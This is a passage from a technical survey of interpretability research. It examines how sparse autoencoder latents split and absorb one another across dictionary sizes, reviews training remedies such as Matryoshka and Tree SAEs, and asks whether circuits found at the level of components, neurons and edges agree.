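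Such failures may reveal little about the network itself. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) considers dictionaries that are optimal under the standard training objective, which penalises total activation. He proves that no latent in such a dictionary is active only when some other latent is. "Digits in base64" would be active only when "base64" was, so an optimal dictionary can't contain both. Training would therefore split "base64" even if the network represented both the general feature and the specific one, so splitting isn't evidence that networks lack hierarchies.

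### Taking large latents apart

If large dictionaries contain combinations, it should be possible to break them down. Leask and colleagues did this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on network activations. They trained it on the 49,152 directions of one of their GPT-2 dictionaries, and it learned 2,304 "meta-latents", with about four active for each direction.

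The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for rugby broke down into meta-latents for sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. To check that these breakdowns were meaningful, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent's own description from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%.

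The meta-latents also resemble the latents of ordinary small SAEs. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest direction from an ordinary SAE of similar size and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. This supports the idea that latents in large SAEs are often combinations of several latents from small ones. It shows these combinations more directly than stitching does, because a latent with four equal, perpendicular parts would have a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with each.

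However, the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. It also analyses only those directions, so it doesn't show that the small dictionary's latents for scientists and Germany are active when the Einstein latent is, or that the network computes "Einstein" from them.

Training also affects how easily latents can be decomposed. *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains an SAE alongside a meta-SAE and penalises latents whose directions the meta-SAE can reconstruct. On GPT-2 Large, this improved automated interpretability scores by 7.6%, but the SAE preserved the model's predictions slightly less well.

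### Comparing what latents do

Both stitching and meta-SAEs compare latents by direction, but two latents with the same direction can be active on entirely different inputs. Leask and colleagues defend comparing directions on the grounds that it takes less computation and measures what a latent contributes to the reconstruction. They also checked it against activation similarity, which measures how much two latents are active together. The two measures were closely related (R² = 0.87) for pairs of latents from their two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries with a cosine similarity above 0.5.

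This result holds for those two dictionaries but is not guaranteed for others. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that similarity in direction and similarity in activation can disagree completely, even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. The children of a perfect split have identical directions but are never active together, so their cosine similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. Conversely, if every blue object in the data were square, "blue" and "square" could have perpendicular directions and an activation similarity of 1.

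Matching by activation can also fail when a latent splits. In the perfect split, a child's activation similarity with its parent is the square root of its share of the parent's squared activation. This is 0.71 for two equal children, 0.58 for three, and 0.38 for the seven days of the week. A researcher who required a similarity of 0.7 would conclude that the weekday latent had disappeared, even though its children together reproduced it exactly.

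Suvorikova and colleagues also define a causal similarity, which compares how the network's output changes when a researcher ablates each latent. If the rest of the network is roughly linear, then

causal similarity ≈ activation similarity × cosine between the latents' effects on the output

The cosine is at most 1, so two latents that are rarely active together can't have a high causal similarity. A child in a three-way split therefore also scores no more than 0.58 on this measure. Researchers can't identify a split by comparing latents one pair at a time with any of these activity-based measures, so they have to ablate the children together.

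*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) takes a similar approach with image models. It pairs each latent in one SAE with a latent in another, then checks whether ablating either has the same effect on the model's output. Because one-to-one pairs can't capture a latent splitting into several, it also fits a weighted sum of all the second SAE's latents to each first-SAE latent's contribution. This second method would suit comparisons between dictionary sizes well, but both this paper and Suvorikova and colleagues' experiments compare SAEs of the same size from different training runs. A wider dictionary supplies more candidate directions, but as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, this doesn't establish that they are the trained model's own features. Matching latents across dictionary sizes by their causal effects seems to be an open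 problem.

### Latents that persist, disappear and return

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. The SAEs had 512 to 131,072 latents, doubling at each step. The researchers matched latents one to one across sizes by activation and called a latent persistent if it had a match in every larger dictionary.

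| Matching method (threshold 0.7) | Persistent latents, Gemini model | Persistent latents, Nemotron model |
|---|---|---|
| cosine between directions | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| correlation between activations | 59.7% | 66.4% |

These figures are for the dictionaries of 4,096 latents, compared with all five larger sizes. Most latents therefore neither split nor disappeared, and the result doesn't depend on matching by direction. The figures don't conflict with the 43% of novel latents in GPT-2, because a larger dictionary can keep most of a smaller one's latents and still add many new ones. Peng and colleagues measured how many of the smaller dictionary's latents survive, while Leask and colleagues measured how many of the larger dictionary's latents are new.

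Some latents that did change fit the tree badly. One latent in a Gemini dictionary of 4,096 latents is active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* franchise. The largest dictionary has separate latents for these, along with a broader one for change. Many inputs that activate the "change" latent don't activate the original one, so it extends beyond the latent it supposedly came from.

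In another case a general latent disappeared and came back. Peng and colleagues looked for a latent that is active on words beginning with "a", and measured the share of words with particular second letters that it caught:

| Dictionary size | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle size, separate latents covered most of these words instead. Going from 2,048 latents down to 512 therefore creates a general unit that the finer dictionary lacks, which violates non-creation. Comparing only the smallest and largest dictionaries would show no violation.

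But these SAEs also differed in their sparsity setting. Peng and colleagues had fixed the number of latents that could be active at once at 32 for the smallest dictionaries and 128 for the largest. When they raised it to 128 for the small dictionaries too, the dip disappeared. A researcher who varies dictionary size therefore has to check that the sparsity setting isn't causing what looks like a change of level.

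Peng and colleagues' largest Gemini dictionary contains 114,762 parent–child pairs, including "Food" and "Potatoes", which Dorrell's theorem seems to rule out. The sparsity setting may also explain this conflict. Dorrell's theorem assumes a penalty on total activation, which discourages a parent and child from being active together. A fixed limit on the number of active latents doesn't discourage this until an input reaches the limit. Peng and colleagues assume that the network has a finite set of basic features, and prove that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. Dorrell doesn't assume this, and shows that a wide enough dictionary keeps splitting until every distinct direction in the data has its own latent. Peng and colleagues' results suggest a stable core up to 131,072 latents, but only in embedding models. They suggest testing the theory next on the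 residual stream, where Leask and colleagues did their work.

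## Why do parent and child features come apart, and can training hold them together?

If a dictionary has one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short", the first should be active whenever the second is. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that this often fails. In a public SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on an early layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B, one latent seems to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score on this task is 0.81, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Yet it is not active on "short", where a different latent for "short", "SHORT" and other variants is active instead.

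To find out which latent supplied the first-letter information, they prompted the model to name each word's first letter and measured how strongly it preferred the right one. On "short", ablating the "short" latent reduced this preference far more than ablating any other latent. They had also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find the direction that carries "starts with S". The "short" latent's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main latent's, but its activation is about five times as large, so it contributes roughly as much letter information as the main latent. When they removed the part of its direction that lies along the probe's and repeated the ablation, the preference no longer dropped. They call this feature absorption.

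Ordinary splitting can be harmless. For example, another SAE has one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and one for words starting with an uppercase "L", and someone who wants to find all of these words can use the two latents together. An absorbed latent is harder to notice because its label is right on nearly every example a researcher is likely to check.

Chanin and colleagues count a word as absorbed if the probe classifies it correctly, none of the first-letter latents activate on it, and a single other latent that points partly along the probe's direction has by far the largest effect when ablated. By this measure, absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The measure probably underestimates absorption, since it ignores cases where the main latent is only weakened or where several latents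 share the absorption. It also stops working after layer 17 of this model, because attention has by then copied the letter to a later position, so ablating latents at the word has little effect.

Absorption also affects comparisons between dictionary sizes. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. With 300 latents, one latent was active on female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the matching latent was not active on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. The two dictionaries still nest by input coverage, because the inputs that activate the three fine latents fall within those that activate the coarse one. But ablating the "female words" latent would remove the information that Lily is female from the small dictionary and not from the large one. Ablating all three fine latents would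 remove it, along with everything else the "Lily" latent carries about the name.

### Why a sparsity price rewards absorption

Suppose a network represents a short word that starts with S as s + t, where s and t are perpendicular directions for "starts with S" and "short". If the "short" latent points along s + t instead of t, it can reconstruct the word without the "starts with S" latent. This lowers the sparsity penalty because one latent is active instead of two, as with a "blue square" latent.

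Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data. A parent feature was present in 25% of inputs and a child feature in 5%, always together with the parent. With a separate latent for each feature, an average of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 latents would be active per input. With absorption, the parent latent is active only on the 20% of inputs that have the parent but not the child, so the average falls to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. The SAE learned absorption. When the features occurred independently, it recovered all of them.

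*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the incentive for absorption exists under both common ways of enforcing sparsity. Absorption directly lowers a penalty on total activation. If training instead sets a fixed limit on the number of active latents, absorption lets the SAE use another latent to reconstruct something else.

### What an optimal dictionary allows

By Dorrell's theorem, an optimal dictionary has no latent that is active only when another one is. This follows from a condition on the latents' directions. For two latents whose directions are at angle θ, −cos θ must lie within the range of (z − m)/m over the inputs where the first latent is off, where z is the second latent's activation and m is its mean over all inputs.

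Suppose "dog" is active on 10% of inputs and "labrador" on 2%, all of which also activate "dog", and each has strength 1 when active. Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the only value is (0 − 0.02)/0.02 = −1. Then cos θ has to be 1, so the two latents have the same direction. At any other angle the dictionary is unstable, because some small change to it would lower the loss.

If "labrador" absorbs its cases, "dog" is active only on the other 8%. When "dog" is off, "labrador" is sometimes on, which adds (1 − 0.02)/0.02 = 49. The range from −1 to 49 includes every possible −cos θ. In the other direction, the range is −1 to 11.5, so that condition also holds. Absorption restores stability by making the two latents mutually exclusive. Dorrell describes it as a form of splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others".

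Dorrell shows that leaving "labrador" out of the dictionary also distorts the "dog" direction, which then has to include some of the labrador direction even if the two are perpendicular in the network. The direction of a coarse latent therefore depends partly on which finer features the dictionary lacks, which is another reason to be careful about matching latents by direction across dictionary sizes.

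Dorrell checked the pairwise condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small. He found no violations among 3,700 latents (about 14 million ordered pairs) on the kind of text used for training, but he did find some when he ran the same SAE on code or on French or German Wikipedia. For example, a latent for French loan words was active across much of French Wikipedia, including every time a latent for "as" or "like" was active. Whether one latent contains another can therefore depend on the text used to measure them.

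These results describe the best possible dictionary, and training may not find it. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with 256 known features, in most cases with some features nested inside others. None recovered all the features, and none had a latent that merged two features, although theory predicts such a latent at the optimum in the simplest nested case. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but with 10 to 28 times the true density of active features. Training for twice as long at one setting changed almost nothing. These were plain SAEs with a weak sparsity penalty, and their codes were far denser than those of SAEs in practical use, so we can't infer much from them about how common absorption is. But they show that we still need to inspect the trained dictionary even when we have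 a proof about the optimum.

### When one parent code is cheaper than several child codes

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, ask when it is cheaper to represent several related things only by what they have in common. Take a family such as fruit. It has a shared direction v, and each member has a direction rᵢ for whatever distinguishes it from the others. All these directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The network represents member i as v + αrᵢ, so α measures how different the members are. If k members are active at once, the activation vector is

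x = kv + α(r₁ + … + r_k)

The cost of a code is its squared error plus λ for each active latent. Using one latent per member gives no error and costs λk. A single latent for v, at strength k, misses the second term, whose squared length is α²k, so it costs α²k + λ. The parent code is at least as cheap when

α²k + λ ≤ λk, which is the same as λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

If k = 3 and α = 0.5, the threshold is λ = 0.75/2 = 0.375. At that value, the three child codes have a loss of 3 × 0.375 = 1.125, and the parent code has the same loss, 0.75 + 0.375 = 1.125. The child codes have the lower loss at λ = 0.3 (0.9 against 1.05), and the parent code has the lower loss at λ = 0.5 (1.25 against 1.5). If only one member is active, the parent code never has the lower loss, because it adds error without using fewer latents.

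The theorem compares only these two codes. Zhang and colleagues also show that combining a parent latent with latents for some of the differences is never better than both. They don't consider a single latent for the exact combination, such as apple, banana and pear together, which would have no error and a loss of only 0.375 in the example. A family of eight has 56 combinations of three, so a small dictionary can't include a latent for each, but a large one might.

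This objective has the D + λC form used in scale-sets theory. The threshold is the parent's scale of appearance, which is the added error, α²k, divided by the number of latents saved, k − 1. But the theory's guarantee of nesting requires a fixed tree, so it doesn't apply to separately trained dictionaries, which have none.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the threshold on artificial data, with 30 combinations of family size and α². In all 30, the sparsity penalty at which the parent code had the lower loss for half the inputs was within 15% of the prediction. This mostly confirms the algebra, because they calculated the two losses directly, without training any SAEs. When they trained SAEs on 16 combinations, 12 matched the prediction to within one step of the sparsity setting. The other four all had a family size of 16, and their dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside latents for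 the differences.

Zhang and colleagues ran their test on a real model with Pythia-160m, a small language model, and families of nouns from WordNet. For each family, they measured how much better the SAE's directions matched the family as a whole than its individual members. This gap should be larger for families with a lower predicted threshold, so the gap and the threshold should be negatively correlated. They held back some families until they had fixed the method. On those families, the correlation was −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11, after controlling for family size. None of 500 random regroupings of the nouns produced a correlation as strong.

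The correlations are strong, but they test only part of the formula. In the formula, k is the number of family members active in one input, but Zhang and colleagues had to use the size of the family instead. Once size is controlled for, most of the variation in the threshold comes from α². The result therefore shows that a shared direction is more prominent when a family's members are similar, which one might expect without the theory. Their original, preregistered measure, based on which latent was most active on each word, failed. Its correlation was +0.41, and the plan required −0.6 or lower. Interventions didn't separate the levels either, since adding a child direction to the residual stream raised the model's preference for the parent category by the same median amount as adding the parent direction.

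Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" to mean almost the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues found. In *HiPACE*, the dictionary keeps the parent latent and loses the children. In the older, firing-based sense, both latents exist, but the child fires in place of the parent on some inputs. The HiPACE threshold therefore doesn't predict when a "starts with S" latent will fail to fire on "short", and a low absorption rate on the first-letter test doesn't show that a dictionary has kept its child latents.

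### Matryoshka SAEs

Since the objective rewards absorption, one remedy is to change the objective. Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAEs, which take their name from Russian nesting dolls, arrange the latents in a fixed order. Several prefixes of the list must each reconstruct the activation vector on their own. Apart from a small term that discourages permanently inactive latents, the loss is

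‖x − x̂(m₁)‖² + ‖x − x̂(m₂)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(mₙ)‖²

where x̂(m) is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone. For Gemma 2 2B, the prefixes had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents.

Suppose "starts with S" is in the first prefix and "short" is only in the second. If the general latent stays active on "short", the first prefix reconstructs s but misses t, for an error of 1. If the general latent is inactive, the error is 2. The second prefix has no error in either case. Absorption still saves an active latent but now adds 1 to the error, so it lowers the total loss only if the penalty per active latent is above 1. This protection depends on the general latent appearing in an earlier prefix than the specific one. If both first appear in the same prefix, no prefix contains the general latent without the specific one, and training favours absorption as much as before.

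With an average of 40 active latents, a Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE, a standard design that sets the average number of active latents. The Matryoshka SAE also needed only one latent per first letter instead of three. However, it explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues found that replacing the model's activations with the Matryoshka SAE's reconstruction hurt the model's predictions about as much as using reconstructions from other SAEs, at least when many latents were active. When Jin and colleagues trained their own versions on the same layer, the Matryoshka SAEs again had the least absorption, but they were the only ones of the five types tested to lose predictive performance.

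Matryoshka training also shows why the two senses of absorption need to be distinguished. If the first prefix already holds the parent, a latent for one child's difference reduces the error by α² and adds a penalty of λ. Zhang and colleagues therefore predict that the threshold drops from α²k/(k − 1) to α², or from 0.375 to 0.25 in the example. Matryoshka training thus makes absorption in their sense start at a lower λ, even though it makes absorption rarer in the firing-based sense.

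### A penalty across inputs

Jin and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no prefixes. Ordinary sparsity penalties look at one input at a time, and theirs looks at each latent's activations across a whole batch. Take the words "sun", "sand" and "short", and write down how active each latent is on the three:

| Dictionary | "starts with S" latent | "short" latent | Total activation | Sum of lengths |
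|---|---|---|---|---|
| no absorption | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2.73 |
| absorption | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1.41) | 3.41 | 2.83 |

The usual penalty is on total activation, which is lower with absorption. The last column treats each list as a vector and adds the two lengths, giving √3 + 1 in the first row and √2 + √2 in the second. This sum is higher with absorption. Jin and colleagues penalize this sum for pairs of latents with similar directions, and give the penalty more weight the more similar the directions are.

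The argument requires the general feature to occur often enough without the specific one. This held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorbing pairs checked. On Gemma 2 2B, the penalty reduced absorption without harming reconstruction, although Matryoshka SAEs still showed less absorption. Jin and colleagues warn that the penalty may also suppress distinct features with fairly similar directions.

### How to recognise a parent

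A Matryoshka SAE puts general latents before specific ones but doesn't record which specific latents belong to which general one. Researchers usually work this out afterwards from activation coverage:

coverage(p, c) = (inputs on which p and c are both active) / (inputs on which c is active)

If the coverage is above a chosen threshold, p counts as a parent of c. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test accepts false parents. One latent in the study is active mainly on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". By coverage, its children include a latent for political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent is active on all of those words, though only very weakly. Another latent is active on 20% of all tokens and has no clear meaning, yet it has perfect coverage of many unrelated latents.

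Cao and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction condition. Let d* be the direction of the child's concept, which they estimate with a linear probe trained to recognise the inputs on which the child is active. If d_p and d_c are the directions of the parent and child latents, all with length 1, the score is

S(p, c) = min(d* · d_c, d* · d_p)

The score is high only if both latents help to reconstruct the child's concept. For "short", with d* along s + t, it can be compared with coverage:

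| Parent and child | Coverage | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" and "short", no absorption | 1 | 0.71 |
| "starts with S" and "short", after absorption | 0 | 0.71 |
| time and political parties | 1 | low |

Coverage wrongly accepts the false parent and rejects a real parent whose child has absorbed its cases. The reconstruction score classifies all three correctly. In practice, though, a probe may give little weight to what the child shares with its siblings, which would lower a real parent's score.

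The reconstruction condition isn't enough on its own either. For a latent that is active on "Monday", a latent for "Mon", "Poly" and other number prefixes ranked second among all latents by similarity to the probe, and the time latent ranked third. The prefix latent would have been the better parent by this measure, but its low coverage rules it out.

### Tree SAEs

Cao and colleagues built both conditions into an SAE. They arrange the latents in two or four levels and assign each latent below the top a parent from a higher level. (Some latents have no parent.) A gate then enforces coverage. If f_c is the activation the child would otherwise have, its actual activation is

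f*_c(x) = f_c(x) if the parent is active on x, and 0 otherwise

The loss encourages the reconstruction condition by adding up the errors after one level, after two levels and so on, as in a Matryoshka SAE. Cao and colleagues prove, in a simplified case with one parent and one child, that this loss steers training away from parents that contribute nothing to the child's concept.

In a comparison on GPT-2 Small, with about 24,000 latents and between 32 and 80 active at a time, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs, and both did much better than a standard TopK SAE. Tree SAEs also reconstructed the activations better than both, so in this comparison holding parent and child features together did not make reconstruction worse. Matching pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time, reconstructed best of all but had more absorption than the standard SAE.

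Tree SAEs have other drawbacks. A child latent whose parent is rarely active gets little training and may never become active. The training procedure periodically moves these latents to other parents, but Cao and colleagues still report more inactive latents than in other designs. Some assigned pairs also fail the reconstruction condition. Tree SAEs did contain far more pairs that met both conditions than the alternatives, but they are trained to produce such pairs.

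### Imposed nesting is not evidence about the network

The architecture of a Tree SAE imposes nesting, so the nesting is not evidence that the network is organised that way. Every assigned child with any activity has a coverage of exactly 1 because of the gate, and the same would be true of a Tree SAE trained on random vectors. Cao and colleagues also chose the number of levels and the size of each one, and both the two-level and the four-level versions trained successfully on the same layer. When the procedure moves an inactive latent, it chooses the new parent by the error remaining per child on that parent's inputs, without considering what either latent means.

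Tests that the training didn't aim for are more informative. In one, Bussmann and colleagues trained a classifier on data in which profession and gender were correlated, such as data where all the nurses were women. They then ablated the latents for gender and checked whether the classifier got better at recognising the profession. In another, they ablated the latents for one category and checked that classifiers for other categories still worked. Matryoshka SAEs did clearly better than the standard designs on both tests, which suggests that their latents separate concepts more cleanly. But Jin and colleagues' SAEs, which have no prefixes, levels or assigned parents, did about as well on both. Good results on these tests therefore don't show that the network has a hierarchy, since a dictionary can evidently achieve them without one.

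## Do circuits found at the component, edge and neuron level agree?

Attention heads, MLP blocks and neurons are parts of the model's architecture, so they don't depend on an SAE's training. A circuit of components and a circuit of neurons can still explain the same behaviour differently. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from two 2026 papers on real language models.

### The same tasks in components and in neurons

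Li and Subramani studied five models on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean expressions, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, two sets of school science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge), and indirect object identification (IOI). In IOI, the model has to complete a sentence like "Ann and Tom met, and Ann gave a book to" with "Tom". The models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with its instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3 4B.

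Patching hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time would take too long, so each unit's effect was estimated with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. EAP-IG, which *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced, applies integrated gradients to the network's units. It multiplies the change in a unit's activation between two prompts by the output's average response to that unit. It uses an average because the response at a single point can be near zero even when a larger change in activation would affect the output. RelP (relevance patching) calculates the response with modified rules that keep the total attribution the same from layer to layer.

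For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the highest-scoring units as that example's circuit. Their main results use the top 10%. The task circuit contains every unit that appears in at least half of the example circuits. If S is the task circuit and Cᵢ the circuit for example i, then

reuse = average over i of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

necessity = (accuracy without a random control set − accuracy without S) / normal accuracy

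specificity gap = (drop from ablating the task's own circuit) − (average drop from ablating each other task's circuit)

Suppose a model normally gets 90% on a task. If ablating the task's own circuit reduces this to 30%, and ablating other tasks' circuits reduces it to 50% on average, the drops are 60 and 40 points, so the specificity gap is 20 points.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
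|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The circuits for different examples of a task share most of their components but few of their neurons. Ablating a task's own components hurts performance on that task about as much as ablating another task's components, but ablating its own neurons hurts far more than ablating another task's neurons. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

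There were exceptions at both levels. Ablating the neuron circuit for IOI did not change accuracy on IOI. Ablating the components that the addition circuit did not share with another task's circuit mainly affected addition, removing 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

### Most MLP blocks are in every component circuit

The component results depend heavily on how many MLP blocks the circuits contain. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% is 24 components. Under EAP-IG, an average of 21.7 of the 24 are MLP blocks.

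This makes high reuse easy to get. If each example picked about 22 of the 26 blocks at random, every block would appear in about 84% of examples and pass the 50% threshold. Reuse would then equal the share of MLP blocks in the example circuits, which is between 83% and 99% depending on the task. Li and Subramani measured between 91% and 100% for this model. Requiring a component to appear in all 1,000 examples is a much harder test, because almost no randomly picked component would pass. Mean reuse across the models was still 38.5% under that rule, so the circuits share a stable core, but it is much smaller than reuse at the 50% threshold suggests.

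The same problem affects specificity. A model that has lost 22 of its 26 MLP blocks will probably fail at any task, whichever task the blocks were selected for. According to the paper's tables of circuit sizes, RelP's circuits for the two Gemma models contain about 8 of the 26 blocks, and the specificity gap for these models is 13 points or more. RelP's circuits for the Llama and Qwen models contain about two thirds of the blocks or more, and the gap is between −1.0 and 1.1 points. Five models aren't enough to establish the cause, but component circuits might look more specific if they were smaller.

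Necessity is also hard to interpret at this level. The random control set is supposed to contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit, all from outside it, but a circuit with 22 of 26 blocks leaves only four to choose from. The necessity of 0.56 may partly reflect removing more MLP blocks from the circuit than from the control.

### Why the neurons vary so much

One of several possible explanations for low reuse among neurons is that a task may have more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual methods assume one mechanism per task without testing this. A set of science questions could easily involve several mechanisms, each with its own stable neurons.

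The cutoff may be another reason for the low reuse. A tenth of Gemma 2 2B's 239,616 neurons is about 24,000, which may be far more than a task needs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position, were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. If only a few hundred neurons matter, small differences in score may decide which thousands of others make each example's top 10%, and these will change from one example to the next. Reuse stayed low when Li and Subramani kept only the top 1%, but that is still about 2,400 neurons. The few neurons that do recur have a mean necessity of about 0.5, so a task can have common neurons that matter even when reuse is low.

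### Neurons and SAE latents

Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with SAE latents, but only on Gemma 2 2B. Under EAP-IG, mean reuse was 17.3% for latents and 9.4% for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition. The specificity gap was 28.3% of normal accuracy for latents and 29.7% for neurons. In these respects, latents behaved much more like neurons than like components. Dictionaries with four times as many latents gave the same reuse on two of the three tasks tested and slightly less on addition, so feature splitting doesn't seem to explain the low reuse.

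In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the units that examples share can differ from the units the model needs. Ablating the 256 latents shared by most examples left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own top 10% of latents lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, dividing its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name vary by example. A circuit built only from recurring units would therefore miss the latents that select the name.

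These results are preliminary. The SAEs left between 6% and 53% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer, and the researchers kept this unexplained part in place when they ablated latents. The latent circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, largely because of how the researchers selected latents. They kept 10% of the latents whose activation differed between the two prompts, and only 10,700 to 31,100 latents differed in each example.

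Arora and colleagues compared sizes more directly by counting the units a circuit needs to reach a given faithfulness. With integrated gradients, circuits built from latents needed somewhat fewer units than those built from neurons, but with RelP the difference disappeared. The choice of coordinates had a larger effect, with neuron circuits about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the individual entries of the MLP blocks' output vectors. Equal size and faithfulness don't show that a latent circuit and a neuron circuit agree, because neither measures whether particular neurons perform the same functions as particular latents.

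### Do the selected neurons lie inside the selected blocks?

The most direct test of nesting would be to count how many neurons in a task's neuron circuit belong to MLP blocks in its component circuit. Li and Subramani had both circuits for every task and model but don't report this count, and nobody else seems to have run the test.

A high count would mean little without a baseline. All MLP blocks in a model have the same number of neurons, so the chance that a random neuron lies inside a selected block is simply the share of blocks selected. Averaging the six tasks in Li and Subramani's tables for EAP-IG at 10% gives:

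| Model | MLP blocks | Average number selected | Share of random neurons inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 21.7 | 84% |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 26 | 22.3 | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 20.6 | 74% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 28 | 21.5 | 77% |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 32.1 | 89% |

If 85% of Gemma's selected neurons lay inside selected blocks, that would be roughly what chance predicts. For addition in the Llama models, all 28 blocks are in the circuit, so the overlap would be 100% whichever neurons were selected. The comparison would be far more informative with only the top 1% of components. In Gemma 2 2B, those are three MLP blocks, which would contain only 12% of randomly chosen neurons.

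Even this baseline is too simple, because important neurons may cluster in a few layers. A better one would keep the neuron circuit fixed and test whether the four blocks actually left out contain unusually few of the selected neurons, compared with all 14,950 ways to leave out 4 of 26 blocks. Other tasks offer a second comparison. If the neurons for science questions fit inside addition's blocks as well as addition's own neurons do, the agreement between the two levels isn't specific to addition.

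The closest published evidence is a comparison of how deep in the network the circuits lie. Under EAP-IG, the neuron circuit lay earlier than the component circuit in only 3 of 30 combinations of model and task. Component circuits may therefore include early blocks that contain few of the selected neurons, which would cast doubt on non-creation. The comparison is rough because component circuits also contain attention heads.

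*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that selects blocks, heads and neurons in a single training run. When the method drops a block, it also drops every neuron in that block, so the neurons it keeps always lie inside the blocks it keeps. Because the method imposes this nesting, as Tree SAEs do, the nesting is not evidence about the network.

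The circuits found by Haider and colleagues show how much the choice of blocks depends on the method. On three tasks in GPT-2, including IOI, their method removed 50–75% of the MLP blocks and 60–91% of the MLP neurons, with accuracy of at least 95.8%. Two methods that remove edges instead, EAP and Edge Pruning, kept every MLP block. Part of this difference comes from the counting rule, because they counted a block as removed by an edge method only if it had no edges left. Their smaller circuits reproduced the full model's output less closely than Edge Pruning's did, with a KL divergence on IOI of 0.47 against 0.17.

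### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

If a circuit keeps a block but only a few of its edges, researchers can test it in two ways. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compare them:

- Edge-level evaluation keeps the clean signal only on the edges in the circuit. Every other edge carries the signal from a corrupted prompt.
- Source-level evaluation looks for every component that sends at least one selected edge, and keeps the clean signal on all of that component's outgoing edges.

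Suppose a circuit contains the edges A → B, B → output and C → output, but leaves out the model's edge A → C. If the model computes the answer through the path A → C → output, edge-level evaluation breaks that path and the circuit fails. Source-level evaluation restores A → C because the circuit already includes another edge from A, so the circuit passes by using an edge it doesn't contain.

Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the difference with a copying task like the one induction heads perform. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, in that order, and the model has to produce the target. They drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data, from low to very high, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to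 1.4 billion parameters, 75 circuits in all. The algorithm they used, ACDC, removes an edge whenever corrupting it changes the model's output by less than a set threshold.

The paper calls the edges common to all five conditions the universal core. The core's accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62 at the edge level and between 0.51 and 0.99 at the source level. The gap between the two levels grew from 22 points in the smallest model to 85 points in the largest.

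The 85 points apply to this core, which is deliberately incomplete. The full circuits for the largest model average 0.88 accuracy at the edge level, so source-level evaluation could add at most 12 points to that average. Source-level evaluation is most misleading when a circuit is missing important edges, because it can make the circuit look almost complete.

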